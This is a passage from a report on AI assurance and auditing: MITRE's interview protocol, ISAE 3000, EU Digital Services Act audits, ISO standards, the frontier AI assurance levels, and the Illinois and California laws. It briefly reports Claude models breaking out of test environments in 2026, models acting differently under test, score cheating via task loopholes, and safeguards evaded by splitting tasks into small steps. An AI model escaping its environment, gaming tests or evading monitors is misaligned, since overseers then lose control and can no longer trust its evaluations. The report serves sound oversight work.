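MITRE's protocol, published in October 2024, has a narrower scope. *Risk Discovery Protocol for AI Assurance (v1.0)* (Ward, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) is a script for finding the risks of a particular system before anyone measures them. The process begins when a customer, called the Stakeholder in the protocol, brings a concern to MITRE's AI Assurance and Discovery Lab. The customer answers written questions, sends background documents and then has about six hours of interviews, usually over two days. Throughout the interviews, the interviewers repeat the answers back so that the customer can correct them.

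The protocol has four phases. In the first, UNDERSTAND, the interviewers ask what problem the system addresses, how it works, where people intervene, and what should happen if everything goes right. The imaginary housing agency might explain that its program ranks applicants and a caseworker makes the final decision.

In IDENTIFY, the customer lists concerns and gives a reason for each. The interviewers classify the reasons, which is a good idea because "we saw applicants with missing records drop to the bottom" is better evidence than "people always worry about this". The interviewers also ask about problems the customer has already solved and problems that might appear as use of the system spreads.

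The interviewers show the customer a fixed list only in DISCOVER. Ward, Stanley and colleagues compiled the list from about 50 documents available by mid-2023 and published it in *The AI Assurance Landscape (v1.0)* (2024). It groups 66 specific needs into 11 categories, such as "secure" and "equitable". The interviewers go through it category by category and ask whether anything in it raises a new concern. They can also present up to three similar cases from past customers, but the library of cases was still only planned in 2024.

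In PRIORITIZE, the customer narrows a long list of needs to about six and describes the worst credible result of neglecting each one. The customer then rates each result's severity and likelihood on five-level scales and says how much risk is acceptable. A NIST matrix combines the two ratings into a risk level. In the protocol's example, very high severity and low likelihood produce a moderate risk. The customer then considers how the answers might change after deployment.

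The order of these steps is a weakness. Customers with ten or more needs cut the list according to how concerned they are, before they rate severity or likelihood. The interviewers encourage them to think about consequences, but customers can still cut a serious danger because it doesn't worry them.

A rating can also depend on whether the customer measures likelihood per year or per use. Suppose a harm occurs once in 500 uses and people use the system 100,000 times a year. The likelihood is "low" per use, but 200 cases a year is "very high" on the annual scale. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that ratings on different scales aren't directly comparable, and have each customer use one scale throughout. This keeps a customer's own ranking roughly consistent, but an outsider who reads only "low" could be badly misled.

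### From a worry to a test

The customer and the lab's testers receive a Priority Report, which ranks the needs and gives the ratings, the reasons and recommendations. It states each worst credible result in a fixed form. One for the housing agency might read: "IF an applicant's records are incomplete AND the caseworker doesn't check them, THEN a family in urgent need loses its place."

*AI Assurance* (Robbins, Eris and colleagues, 2024) describes a four-step process that begins with discovery. The team then estimates and ranks the risks, evaluates them, often by testing, and finally manages them. The team records the results in an assurance plan and updates it for as long as the system is in use. Robbins and colleagues want the components of each risk, such as its likelihood, to be testable.

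The agency's claim is easy to turn into a test. If the agency rates the likelihood as "very low" (less than once in 1,000 uses), testers would need about 3,000 independent uses without a case to support that rating at 95% confidence (0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05). They would still have to decide what counts as losing a place and how to choose realistic applications. PREP-Eval covers these decisions, and a Priority Report would be a good starting point for its first phase, when a team sets its goals.

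Until somebody does the testing, however, the ratings are only the customer's opinion. The housing agency would be rating harm to families who aren't taking part, and it would have an interest in the program going ahead.

### Whether interviews find what lists and tests miss

MITRE's protocol has interviewers ask open questions before they show the customer its fixed list, which partly makes up for the list's gaps. Interviewers are also meant to challenge the customer's assumptions and to ask at the end about needs the list doesn't cover. Someone who knows about a danger therefore gets several chances to mention it.

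Interviews are much less useful for finding problems that the interviewees don't know about. Before the 2026 break-ins, Anthropic and its outside evaluator would probably have told an interviewer, wrongly, that the test environments had no internet access. The "Reduce Harm" item on MITRE's list covers unintended harms of all types, which is too broad to prompt anyone to check a network connection.

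Carnegie Mellon's approach might have done a little better, because its assessors talk to several people and can compare their answers. If they had asked staff at both companies who was responsible for cutting off the internet, they might have uncovered the misunderstanding. But its 41 topics are a fixed list too, and one of the experts said the framework would need updating as AI development changes. MITRE's planned library of cases could be more valuable than either list, because customers would learn from it about dangers that other people had already run into.

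Neither institution has shown that its process finds problems that ordinary testing misses. Testing did reveal, though late, that the document-tagging tool was poorly received. Kim and colleagues argue that assurance at the start would have made the failure cheaper. That is plausible, but staff may be more candid about a project after it has failed. The missing information at the housing agency is a better example of a problem that testing could miss, since a test of accuracy wouldn't have revealed it, but the researchers didn't compare their findings with those of the agency's own testing.

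MITRE tried its wider four-step process on five systems, including a healthcare robot and an augmented-reality microscope. Its executive summary, *AI Assurance* (2024), describes these pilots as lightweight and rapid. The lessons it reports are mostly about defining issues clearly and communicating well. It doesn't count the problems the pilots found or compare the process with ordinary testing. Ward and colleagues also don't report testing whether the interview protocol works.

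A fair comparison would be relatively easy to design. Researchers could give a team of interviewers and a team of ordinary testers the same systems, some with faults known only to the researchers, then count the faults each team found and the hours it spent.

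## Professional assurance standards: ISAE 3000, platform audits and ISO certification

Accountants, unlike Carnegie Mellon or MITRE, use "assurance" to mean a signed conclusion on whether a claim meets stated criteria. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes standards for accountants around the world. Its general standard for claims about anything other than past financial results, such as a company's record on pollution, is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013). The standard has no rules specific to AI, but it covers any subject that people can identify and measure consistently.

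### The parties and the claim

Every engagement has at least three parties. The responsible party answers for the thing under examination, the practitioner examines it, and the intended users rely on the practitioner's report. An engagement also has a measurer, who applies the criteria, and an engaging party, who hires the practitioner. One of the first three parties may fill either role.

Suppose the online shop from the refund example wants to convince its bank that the shop's AI agent makes few mistakes. The shop is the responsible party, and its evaluation team is the measurer. An outside accountant is the practitioner, and the bank is the intended user. Because the shop pays the accountant, the shop is also the engaging party.

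The accountant checks whether the shop's claim about the agent is materially wrong, which roughly means wrong enough to affect the bank's decision. The IAASB counts omissions as misstatements, so an accountant might have to object if a developer ran nine benchmarks and published only the best three.

In an attestation engagement, the practitioner checks a measurement that someone else has made. In a direct engagement, the practitioner also does the measuring. But a testing firm that runs a benchmark and reports a score hasn't necessarily given assurance. If it reaches no conclusion about whether the system meets stated criteria, its work is closer to an agreed-upon procedures engagement, in which the accountant carries out steps agreed with the client and reports only the factual findings.

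The practitioner must be independent of the client. The accountants' code of ethics covers financial interests in the client, fees that depend on the outcome, long association with it, and other services sold to it. An accountant who had helped the shop design its agent would have trouble accepting this job.

### Criteria for a refund

The accountant can't normally accept the work as an assurance engagement unless there are suitable criteria. In this case, the criteria are the rules for deciding whether the agent handled an enquiry correctly. IAASB requires criteria to be:

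- relevant, so that the result helps the bank decide (counting polite replies wouldn't)
- complete, so that they omit nothing likely to change the bank's decision, such as the size of the mistaken refunds
- reliable, so that different practitioners would get reasonably consistent results
- neutral, or free from bias
- understandable to the bank

Neutrality is the hardest of these to satisfy here, because the agent's 85.0% success rate depends on the handover rule that the shop's team adopted after its pilot. PREP-Eval doesn't require any outsider to agree with that change, but an accountant would have to decide whether the new rule was fair before accepting the result.

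Many common claims about AI fail at this stage because they are too vague. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, points out that nobody can audit the claim that a system is fair. An auditor can check whether a hiring system selects people from different groups at rates within a stated tolerance. (Brown's firm, BABL AI, sells audits of this kind.)

Accountants normally presume that criteria are suitable if they are relevant to the users and come from either the law or a recognised expert body that follows an open process. Most criteria for AI systems come from neither source, so accountants have to do more work to establish that the criteria are suitable.

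### Evidence that the company can't simply supply

The accountant then needs enough relevant and reliable evidence. The IAASB warns that more evidence may not make up for poor quality. For example, regrading 10,000 of the agent's answers wouldn't help much if the shop had already deleted the failures. Evidence is generally more reliable when it comes from outside the company, when the accountant obtains it directly, and when it is documented.

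A practitioner could, for example, ask the company that hosts the model for its logs and check them for test runs from before the team registered its plan, since a registry alone can't reveal these runs.

The practitioner must also ask the shop to confirm in writing that it has handed over all the relevant information it knows about, but this confirmation isn't sufficient evidence on its own. If the practitioner can't get enough evidence, they can qualify the conclusion, decline to give one or withdraw. METR did something similar when it refused to treat any of its three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol as a robust measurement.

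The accountant will often need help from an AI specialist, and has to assess that person's competence and objectivity. IAASB (2026) has amended its standards on the use of outside experts for assurance engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026. The accountant remains solely responsible for the conclusion.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

Practitioners offer two levels of assurance. Suppose the shop makes this claim: "From April to June 2026, version 3.1 of our agent correctly resolved at least 80% of refund enquiries under the rules in Appendix A." If the accountant found no material error, the conclusion might read:

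| Level | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | "In our opinion, the shop's claim is correct, in all material respects, under the rules in Appendix A." |
| Limited assurance | "Based on our procedures and the evidence we obtained, we found nothing that leads us to believe the shop's claim is materially wrong under the rules in Appendix A." |

A limited assurance conclusion may rest on far less work than a reasonable assurance one, though a busy reader could easily take the two to mean the same thing. For reasonable assurance, the accountant has to examine the shop's relevant controls, such as those that stop staff deleting failed enquiries, and might regrade several hundred answers. For limited assurance, interviewing the team, comparing the monthly success rates and regrading a few dozen answers might be enough.

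Limited assurance also ranges from slightly more than a trivial increase in the user's confidence to just short of reasonable assurance. The IAASB therefore requires the report to summarise the work and warn readers that the assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance. A practitioner cannot switch to limited assurance merely because they can't find enough evidence for reasonable assurance.

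Neither level corresponds to a number such as 95% confidence. The shop's margin of 2.1 points allows for chance in which enquiries were sampled, but the accountant also has to consider whether somebody altered the records or misread the rules. The IAASB treats the level of assurance as a matter of professional judgement and says it can't ordinarily be quantified.

The conclusion would also cover only version 3.1 from April to June, not version 3.2 in July. The accountant must issue a written report, not just a badge for the shop's website, and anyone who sees the badge must have ready access to the report.

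### Audits under the Digital Services Act

Accountants apply these methods to algorithms under the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA). The Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor at least once a year to check their compliance. Its obligations cover matters such as advertising, the protection of children, and recommender systems, which choose what each user sees.

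*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (European Commission, 2024) requires audits to provide reasonable assurance, defined as a "high but not absolute" level. The auditor's conclusion on each obligation is positive, positive with comments, or negative. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

Before starting, the auditor analyses the risks of reaching a wrong conclusion, then designs the tests and sets a threshold for material failure. The final report must describe this plan and any later changes to it. This resembles pre-registration, except that the auditor doesn't have to deposit the plan anywhere beforehand, so readers have to trust the auditor's account.

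The auditor must always test the platform's internal controls and analyse information about its compliance. Direct tests of an algorithm are compulsory only if the auditor has reasonable doubts or considers such tests necessary. The regulation's preamble also recommends methods such as reproducing a platform's accuracy figures or testing its systems in a simulated environment. An auditor could follow the binding rules and still rely mostly on documents for an obligation that raised no doubts.

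The audit report on Google Play, Google's app store, is an example of an attestation engagement (Google, 2025). In it, Google's management first states whether the service complied with each part of the Act, and the accountants' assurance report follows.

### What the auditors concluded

In the first round, in 2024, auditors examined 19 services. According to Compact (2026), a Dutch magazine, every audit report except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions. Most of the second round came out in late 2025. KPMG's *2024/2025 Digital Services Act Audit Report Analysis* (2026) compares the two:

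| Conclusion | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

These percentages seem to count conclusions on individual obligations. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* reports a second-round sample of 21 platforms and two search engines. KPMG carries out some of these audits, so it has an interest in showing that they lead to improvement. The platforms may well have complied better in the second year, but the two rounds covered different sets of services, and platforms may also have learned what auditors wanted to see.

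The overall opinions are harder to interpret. In its response to the second round, Google (2025) reports that the accounting firm EY found its services compliant with 331 obligations, 94% of those audited. Every service nevertheless received a negative overall opinion. Google objects that the rule gives an inaccurate picture, since a negative conclusion may concern only how a platform documents its compliance.

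Google benefits from this argument, but the argument has merit. Carnegie Mellon's framework has a similar weakness, because it gives a whole system the rating of its worst stage. For a reader who wants to know whether YouTube protects children, the conclusion on that obligation is more useful than the overall opinion.

The platforms also choose and pay their auditors. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was more critical than other firms, and some of its unfavourable findings concerned matters that the European Commission was already investigating. X then replaced it with BDO, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). The switch doesn't prove that BDO was more lenient, but auditors now know that a harsh report could lose them a client.

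### Benchmarks written by the platforms

Some of the Act's obligations are easy to check. Platforms must publish transparency reports, for example, and an auditor can see whether a report came out on time, in the right format and with accurate figures. Others are much vaguer. A platform that children can use must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to protect them, but the audit regulation sets no figure for how much protection is enough.

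The European Commission filled this gap with the platforms' own benchmarks. Before the audit, the platform gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its compliance, and the auditor bases the audit criteria on them. If the auditor finds the platform compliant by those benchmarks but has remarks about the benchmarks themselves, the conclusion should be "positive with comments".

Suppose a video platform decides that its recommendations are safe enough if no more than 2% of the videos it shows to 13-year-olds encourage self-harm. An auditor could confirm that the platform meets this target, comment that the target seems too lax, and still give a positive conclusion. A strict auditor might refuse to accept the target, but that isn't the obvious course under the rules.

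A memorandum attached to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 20.10.2023* (2023), in the version sent to the Council of the EU, summarises comments on the draft. Auditing firms had warned that it would be difficult to set criteria without benchmarks from the platforms or from third parties. They feared that results wouldn't be comparable and that their own independence might suffer. Some respondents suggested that third parties could write the criteria, possibly through formal standards. That would have been better for neutrality but would have taken time.

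The auditors' concern about comparability was justified. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared reports on eight platforms' compliance with a rule about disclosing influencer marketing. All eight passed, even though the auditors seemed to interpret the rule differently and some checked much more rigorously than others. Readers couldn't detect these differences from the passes alone.

Brown thinks the auditors handled questions about procedure well, such as whether a platform had a process for managing risk, but struggled to assess how algorithms behaved because there were hardly any technical criteria. Each firm had to develop its own from the text of the law.

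He also presents the audits as proof that ISAE 3000 works for algorithms, and says that the Commission explicitly based its method on the standard. The regulation shares much of the standard's vocabulary, but its articles don't name ISAE 3000, and the report template only asks auditors to list any auditing standards they used. BABL AI, which he founded, had lobbied the Commission to take this approach, so he is not a neutral judge of the result.

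Publishing the benchmarks prominently would be a practical improvement, because a parent or regulator who can see the 2% target can at least object to it. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) counts the benchmarks among the few useful disclosures in the first audit reports.

### What an ISO certificate covers

A company that sells AI may advertise a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international management system standard for AI. The standard covers policies, responsibilities, risk processes and records. The certificate means that an outside body has found that the company's management of AI conforms to the standard.

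Certification of a management system doesn't mean that anyone has established how well a particular product works. Brown gives the example of a company with excellent AI governance documents and a hiring model that produces biased results. An auditor who checks only the management system could find that the company has a procedure for testing for bias, assigns someone to it and keeps records, without learning that the test itself was poor.

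ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify these management systems. It may make the certificates more consistent, but they still don't cover individual AI systems. Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models* notes this gap and adds that the standard is not yet aligned with ISAE 3000. The article concludes that these two ISO standards alone can't provide the assurance that the EU's AI Act requires.

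An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore gives a buyer some evidence that the seller takes governance seriously, but little reason to believe a claim that the seller's chatbot gives correct medical advice 95% of the time.

### Standards for testing laboratories

ISO/IEC 17025 is closer to the work of an AI evaluator. It covers testing and calibration laboratories, such as those that test drinking water or electrical equipment. It requires competent staff, impartial work, suitable methods and an evaluation of measurement uncertainty. An accreditation body checks whether a laboratory meets the standard for particular kinds of test.

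A laboratory that uses a published standard method has to verify that it can perform the method properly. If it invents a method or uses a standard one outside its intended scope, it has to validate the method, which means showing that the method suits its intended use. Validation would be demanding for AI evaluators, who rarely check the construct validity of their benchmarks.

The rules on uncertainty would help too, since they require laboratories to consider every significant source of uncertainty, including sampling. METR's confidence interval for GPT-5.6 Sol wouldn't have met this requirement on its own, because it left out the effect of the rule for scoring cheating.

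ISO/IEC 17025 also requires a laboratory that declares a pass or fail to use a decision rule, which specifies how it accounts for uncertainty. Under the registered handover rule, the refund agent scored 81.0% ± 2.4 points against a target of 80%. It passes if only the central estimate has to be above 80%, but fails if the whole range does. A team using PREP-Eval can fix such a rule in advance, while ISO/IEC 17025 requires the laboratory to state the one it used.

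Laboratories compare their results with those of other laboratories where they can. Doing the same for AI evaluations might reveal differences in prompts or software that cause some conflicting scores. But agreement between laboratories wouldn't show that the test was good.

Standards for testing AI are still incomplete. ISO and IEC have published guidance on testing AI-based systems (ISO/IEC TR 29119-11) and a specification for measuring how well machine-learning models classify things (ISO/IEC TS 4213). They are also developing a series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119. In May 2026, Brown described the standards bodies as still working on documents that would eventually cover technical claims about AI systems. An evaluator of a general-purpose chatbot therefore can't yet look up an accepted method for most of the properties that customers care about, as a water laboratory can.

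### What a protocol supplies and what it lacks

PREP-Eval and NIST's draft practices for benchmark evaluations cover much of the technical work that ISAE 3000 leaves to the measurer. They provide much less of what makes an accountant's conclusion worth having:

| | PREP-Eval | NIST's draft practices | ISAE 3000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | A team may evaluate its own system, and outside review is optional | Developers, deployers and outside testers can all use them | The practitioner must be independent |
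| Suitability of criteria | The team justifies its choice of test and measures | The evaluator considers whether a benchmark measures the property directly or is only a proxy | The practitioner judges the criteria against five requirements and normally declines the work if they fail |
| Evidence threshold | The team sets its own sample size and margin of error | The evaluator reports the uncertainty but decides how much is acceptable | The practitioner needs enough reliable evidence to support the level of assurance |
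| Form of conclusion | A report with estimates, limitations and deviations from the plan | Results, with claims limited to what the benchmark supports | A signed opinion, which may be qualified, adverse or withheld |
| Competence | Task lists guide newcomers, who need no qualification | Written for technical staff, who need no qualification | The practitioner needs training in assurance and enough knowledge of the subject |
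| Liability | Assigns none | Voluntary, and assigns none | The practitioner is solely responsible for the conclusion, but legal liability depends on contracts and national law |

The last row is easy to overstate, because ISAE 3000 doesn't give the bank a right to sue the accountant. But the accountant must sign the opinion and belongs to a firm with quality controls and a code of ethics, so there is someone to hold responsible if the opinion is careless. An evaluator that follows PREP-Eval badly may never have to answer to anyone outside its own organisation.

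ISAE 3000 isn't a substitute for a protocol, because it governs the practitioner's work and not the measurer's. The IAASB says that the measurer needs a reasonable basis for its figures and that the practitioner's report can't replace the measurer's own processes. PREP-Eval is a good way to build that basis. In the refund example, it would give the accountant a list of the 1,067 enquiries, the grading rules, the graders' rate of agreement and a record of each change to the plan. Without these, the accountant would have to reconstruct the evaluation or turn down the job.

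The standard also allows a practitioner to give assurance on the narrower claim that the shop followed PREP-Eval, since a claim can concern a process. This assurance would protect the bank if the shop lied about its procedure, but not if the shop faithfully followed the protocol with a bad test. Anyone who reads "independently assured" in an advertisement would therefore need to check whether the assurance covers the result or only the procedure.

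### Whether AI fits the accountants' rules

Brown argues for extending the existing standards. Accountants have spent decades working out how to define independence, weigh evidence and word an opinion. If AI specialists start again without this experience, they will waste time and may end up with weaker rules. In April 2026, Virginia's legislature ordered a study, due by 1 November, of whether independent organisations could verify AI models. Brown thinks ISAE 3000 already supplies a structure for almost all the study's questions.

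Sustainability reporting offers a precedent. In 2021, 99% of the world's largest audit firms used ISAE 3000 or national equivalents, according to FM magazine's *IAASB approves new global sustainability assurance standard*. IAASB later approved a separate standard to replace it for sustainability work. AI could follow the same path, with accountants using the general standard until they know enough to write one specific to AI.

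One objection is that AI systems are stochastic. A company's bank balance on 31 December is a single number, but a chatbot may answer the same question correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday. Brown acknowledges that nobody has settled how many answers an auditor should sample, or how random variation affects what counts as a material error.

Randomness alone isn't a very strong reason to reject ISAE 3000. An auditor can sample a chatbot's answers and calculate a margin of error, as the shop's team did. ISAE 3000 already applies to variable subjects, and gives customer satisfaction as an example of something people might measure in different ways.

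Materiality is a harder problem. In a set of accounts, an error of €50 is usually too small to matter, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out. But if a chatbot tells one user in 100,000 how to make a nerve agent, the 99,999 harmless answers don't offset it. An auditor would need far more evidence to rule out such a rare failure than to estimate an average success rate, and sampling ordinary conversations would probably miss it.

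AI systems can also change quickly. If a provider updates a model the week after the auditor signs, the opinion is out of date. The IAASB deals with this by limiting the conclusion to a stated period, which is honest but doesn't much help a customer using the new version. Unlike a ledger, a model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. ISAE 3000 requires practitioners to be sceptical of people who might mislead them, but it has no procedure for models that behave differently under test.

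Even standards that fit AI audits could do harm, by giving weak evidence the authority of a professional opinion. The DSA audits show how this might happen, since a platform can help set the criteria, choose the auditor and then publish a positive conclusion. Many competing standards would make this worse, because a company could pick the easiest. Strict standards might also leave the work to a few large firms that can afford the paperwork. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body quoted by Brown, wants a field that is "plural rather than in the hands of a few consultancies".

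Most of these risks come from who controls the audit rather than from the accountants' rules. Without any standard, a company could still choose its own test and call the result independent assurance, and outsiders would have even less basis for objecting. The DSA at least made platforms disclose enough for critics to compare eight reports and notice that reports with the same verdict relied on different checks.

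Letting someone other than the company choose the criteria would remove much of the danger. The IAASB considers an engagement more likely to have a rational purpose if the intended users of the assurance report helped to select the criteria. For the refund agent, the bank could set the 80% target and the handover rule before the test. For a chatbot that might reveal how to make a weapon, the report's intended users include the public, so a regulator would probably have to choose the criteria.

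## Outside audits of frontier AI developers

An accountant might sign an opinion on one version of a shop's refund agent, but the company that built the underlying model may be running many other versions, some available only to its own staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outsiders audit the whole company. It focuses on frontier developers, whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the best.

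The auditors would get secure access to confidential information. They would check whether the company's claims about safety and security are true, and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, harmful mistakes by AI systems, theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

The paper has nearly 50 authors, who don't necessarily agree with all of it. Several work for organisations, such as METR and the product-testing company UL Solutions, that could expect business if the idea caught on.

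### Why testing the model isn't enough

An auditor could test a developer's public chatbot and correctly find that it reliably refuses to help with cyberattacks, even though the company is a serious danger. Its staff may be using a more capable model with fewer safeguards. An engineer may loosen a filter the following week. The chatbot may refuse to plan an attack but carry one out when another program gives it the work in small steps. Or a thief may copy the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and run it without safeguards.

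Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an auditor treats a true finding about one part of a company as a finding about the whole. This error can also make a company look worse than it is, because strong controls may keep a model with alarming abilities fairly safe.

They therefore want auditors to examine computing hardware and governance as well as models. Records of how the company used its hardware may reveal an undisclosed large training run. Governance includes who can approve a release and what pressures the people who wrote a safety report faced. Knowing this helps an auditor decide how far to trust the company's documents.

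The break-ins by Claude models in 2026 support this argument. An auditor who looked only at Anthropic's public products would have had no reason to inspect the test environments where the break-ins started. A company-wide audit might have included those environments, but only if someone had thought to check an outside contractor's systems.

A wider audit is harder to turn into one conclusion, though. If the models do well in tests but the controls on staff access are poor, the auditor has to decide what that means for the company's overall risk. Brundage and colleagues say a standard method for combining such findings still needs research, so for now the conclusion depends heavily on the lead auditor's judgement.

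### Four levels of assurance

The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Auditors at higher levels take less on trust:

| Level | Time | Main access | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a system, its written reasoning and a few internal documents | Abilities that are hard to draw out, undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment |
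| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months, at least | Some of the inner workings of key systems, samples of training logs, detailed safety documents and interviews with staff | Problems in anything the auditor didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | All models, training data and internal messages about safety, with authority to examine anything | Deception that corrupts the monitoring or involves several parties |
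| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Full access for several independent teams, tamper-evident logs and inspections at short notice | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor would also rerun some of the company's own tests and check that customers get the same model that the auditor examined. An auditor would need to work at AAL-3 or higher to say with much confidence that the company had no large undisclosed training runs. AAL-4 borrows from arms control and is meant to work even if the company is trying hard to cheat. It might one day be used to check compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

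Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they thought AAL-1 was already achievable and AAL-2 could be by mid-year. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, partly because an auditor would struggle to prove that nobody had carried a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

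The labels could mislead people. "Limited assurance" is an accountants' term, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AAL-1 work wouldn't qualify as an audit under some other professions' standards. The levels also describe how much auditors do and see, not how often they are right, and nobody yet knows how often an AAL-2 audit would miss a serious problem. The paper suggests measuring whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, which would be a good start.

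More access also doesn't fix a flawed test. Even with access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning, METR couldn't get a robust time horizon from tasks with loopholes. An AAL-2 auditor who reran a company's test with the same loopholes could get the same misleading score and report that the result was reproducible. Auditors are supposed to check construct validity too, but readers can't tell how well they did so from the level on the front of the report.

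### Registering the tests

Brundage and colleagues advise auditors to pre-register their evaluation protocols, including the questions, the metrics and the criteria for success. Like the AI Security Institute's advance plans, pre-registration works best if the auditor hasn't yet had access to the model.

The developer could still prepare for the test if it knew the questions. The proposal is therefore that companies shouldn't view, keep or train on the auditor's questions or the model's answers without permission, and that tests should run in secure environments where the auditor can't copy the model and the company can't watch. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute have tried such an arrangement, but only with small systems that weren't in commercial use.

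Auditors also need the freedom to follow up surprises. If an auditor notices that a week of logs is missing, they need to be able to search for them, even though a registered plan is unlikely to include that search. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to change the scope of their work as they go, and consider loosely structured red-teaming essential for finding new problems.

An audit can include both planned and exploratory tests if the auditor registers the tests behind the main conclusion and labels everything else as exploratory. Readers should be much more suspicious of reassuring results from unplanned tests than of worrying ones. If an auditor discovers that a model can break out of its test environment, it matters little that the test wasn't planned. But if the model failed the planned safety test and passed a different one that the auditor added later, readers have good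 reason to doubt the pass.

The company could correct factual errors in the draft report, and the auditor would record the company's objections. If the company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion. The board would get the full report, but the public might see only a summary of the scope, the assurance level and the conclusions.

### What a company's own auditors can vouch for

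Many large companies have internal auditors, who check the company's controls and report directly to the board. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) consider what such a team could do at an AI developer, drawing mainly on professional standards and experience in other industries.

Internal auditors could examine the model itself, for example by checking that tests for dangerous abilities are valid and that filters block harmful answers. These findings go out of date quickly because people keep discovering new ways around the filters. These checks also don't test whether someone could steal the model.

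Checks of the surrounding systems, such as access controls, monitoring and incident response, stay accurate for longer. They can show that the company would notice if a user got around the safeguards, but not how often that happens.

Audits of governance cost the least, and their findings stay valid the longest. These audits cover who can approve a release, what information reaches the board, and whether the company keeps its safety commitments. But a company can have excellent written procedures while its technical controls fail. Before its data breach in 2017, the credit agency Equifax had documented its risks and its procedures for handling incidents, but it hadn't fixed known weaknesses in its software, which attackers exploited.

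A company's own staff can inspect its most sensitive material without taking it off the premises, and they can check over several years whether managers fix the problems. They are less convincing to outsiders, who may feel that the company is assessing itself. If the auditors come from the safety team, they may also be checking controls they helped design.

Gomez and colleagues think the most flexible arrangement is for an audit chief inside the company to bring in outside specialists. Their example is METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to a detailed list of assumptions rather than inspecting the sensitive evidence directly. This protected Anthropic's secrets, but it made METR's conclusions depend on the quality of those answers.

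Brundage and colleagues consider an internal audit team too dependent on the company to provide credible assurance on its own. That seems right for the public. But a board needs to find out whether its managers are telling it the truth, and internal auditors can help a great deal with that.

Internal audit may also be enough to meet Commitment 8 of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. This commitment requires a developer that signs the Code to make someone responsible for assessing whether its processes for managing systemic risks are adequate, and to report the results to its board or an equivalent body. According to Gomez and colleagues, the developer can have either insiders or outsiders do this work.

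The Code requires model evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, which gives the assessor some criteria for judging them. But these criteria describe a good test without giving the developer steps to follow, as a protocol would. Two competent assessors might easily disagree about whether a simulated cyberattack is realistic enough to have external validity.

### Illinois requires an annual audit

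Illinois is the first American state to require large frontier developers to hire independent auditors. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Governing (2026) reports that the bill passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, with support from AI companies.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028 if they had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, though the developer may insist that the auditor read it on the premises and take no copies.

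The developer writes most of the criteria. It must publish and follow a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risks. The Act lists ten topics for the framework, such as cybersecurity and the use of models inside the company. But the developer chooses the thresholds at which it considers a model's abilities dangerous.

Suppose a company's framework requires it to delay a release only if the model can design a new biological weapon without human help. An auditor might think this threshold absurdly high but could still conclude that the company had complied. The European platform audits have the same weakness, since platforms supply the benchmarks. The Illinois auditor can check slightly more, because the framework must also describe how the developer incorporates recognised standards and industry best practices.

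The Act covers a narrower range of harms than Brundage and colleagues propose. A catastrophic risk has to involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Addiction to a chatbot and ordinary mistakes in medical advice wouldn't count.

The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls and describe the methods used. The lead auditor signs the report. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

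The audit provisions don't specify whether the auditor must provide limited or reasonable assurance, name an evaluation protocol, or expressly require the auditor to test a model. They require the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI. One auditor might spend three weeks reading policies and another four months rerunning tests, and both could plausibly claim to have followed best practice.

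The published description of the auditor's methods is important because it should let readers distinguish three weeks of reading from four months of testing, unless the developer redacts too much.

### California approves auditors but doesn't require audits

California took a different approach with SB 813, which its governor approved on 9 September 2026 (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must set out how AI auditors can qualify as "independent verification organisations". Applicants must show that they are competent and independent, and they propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods.

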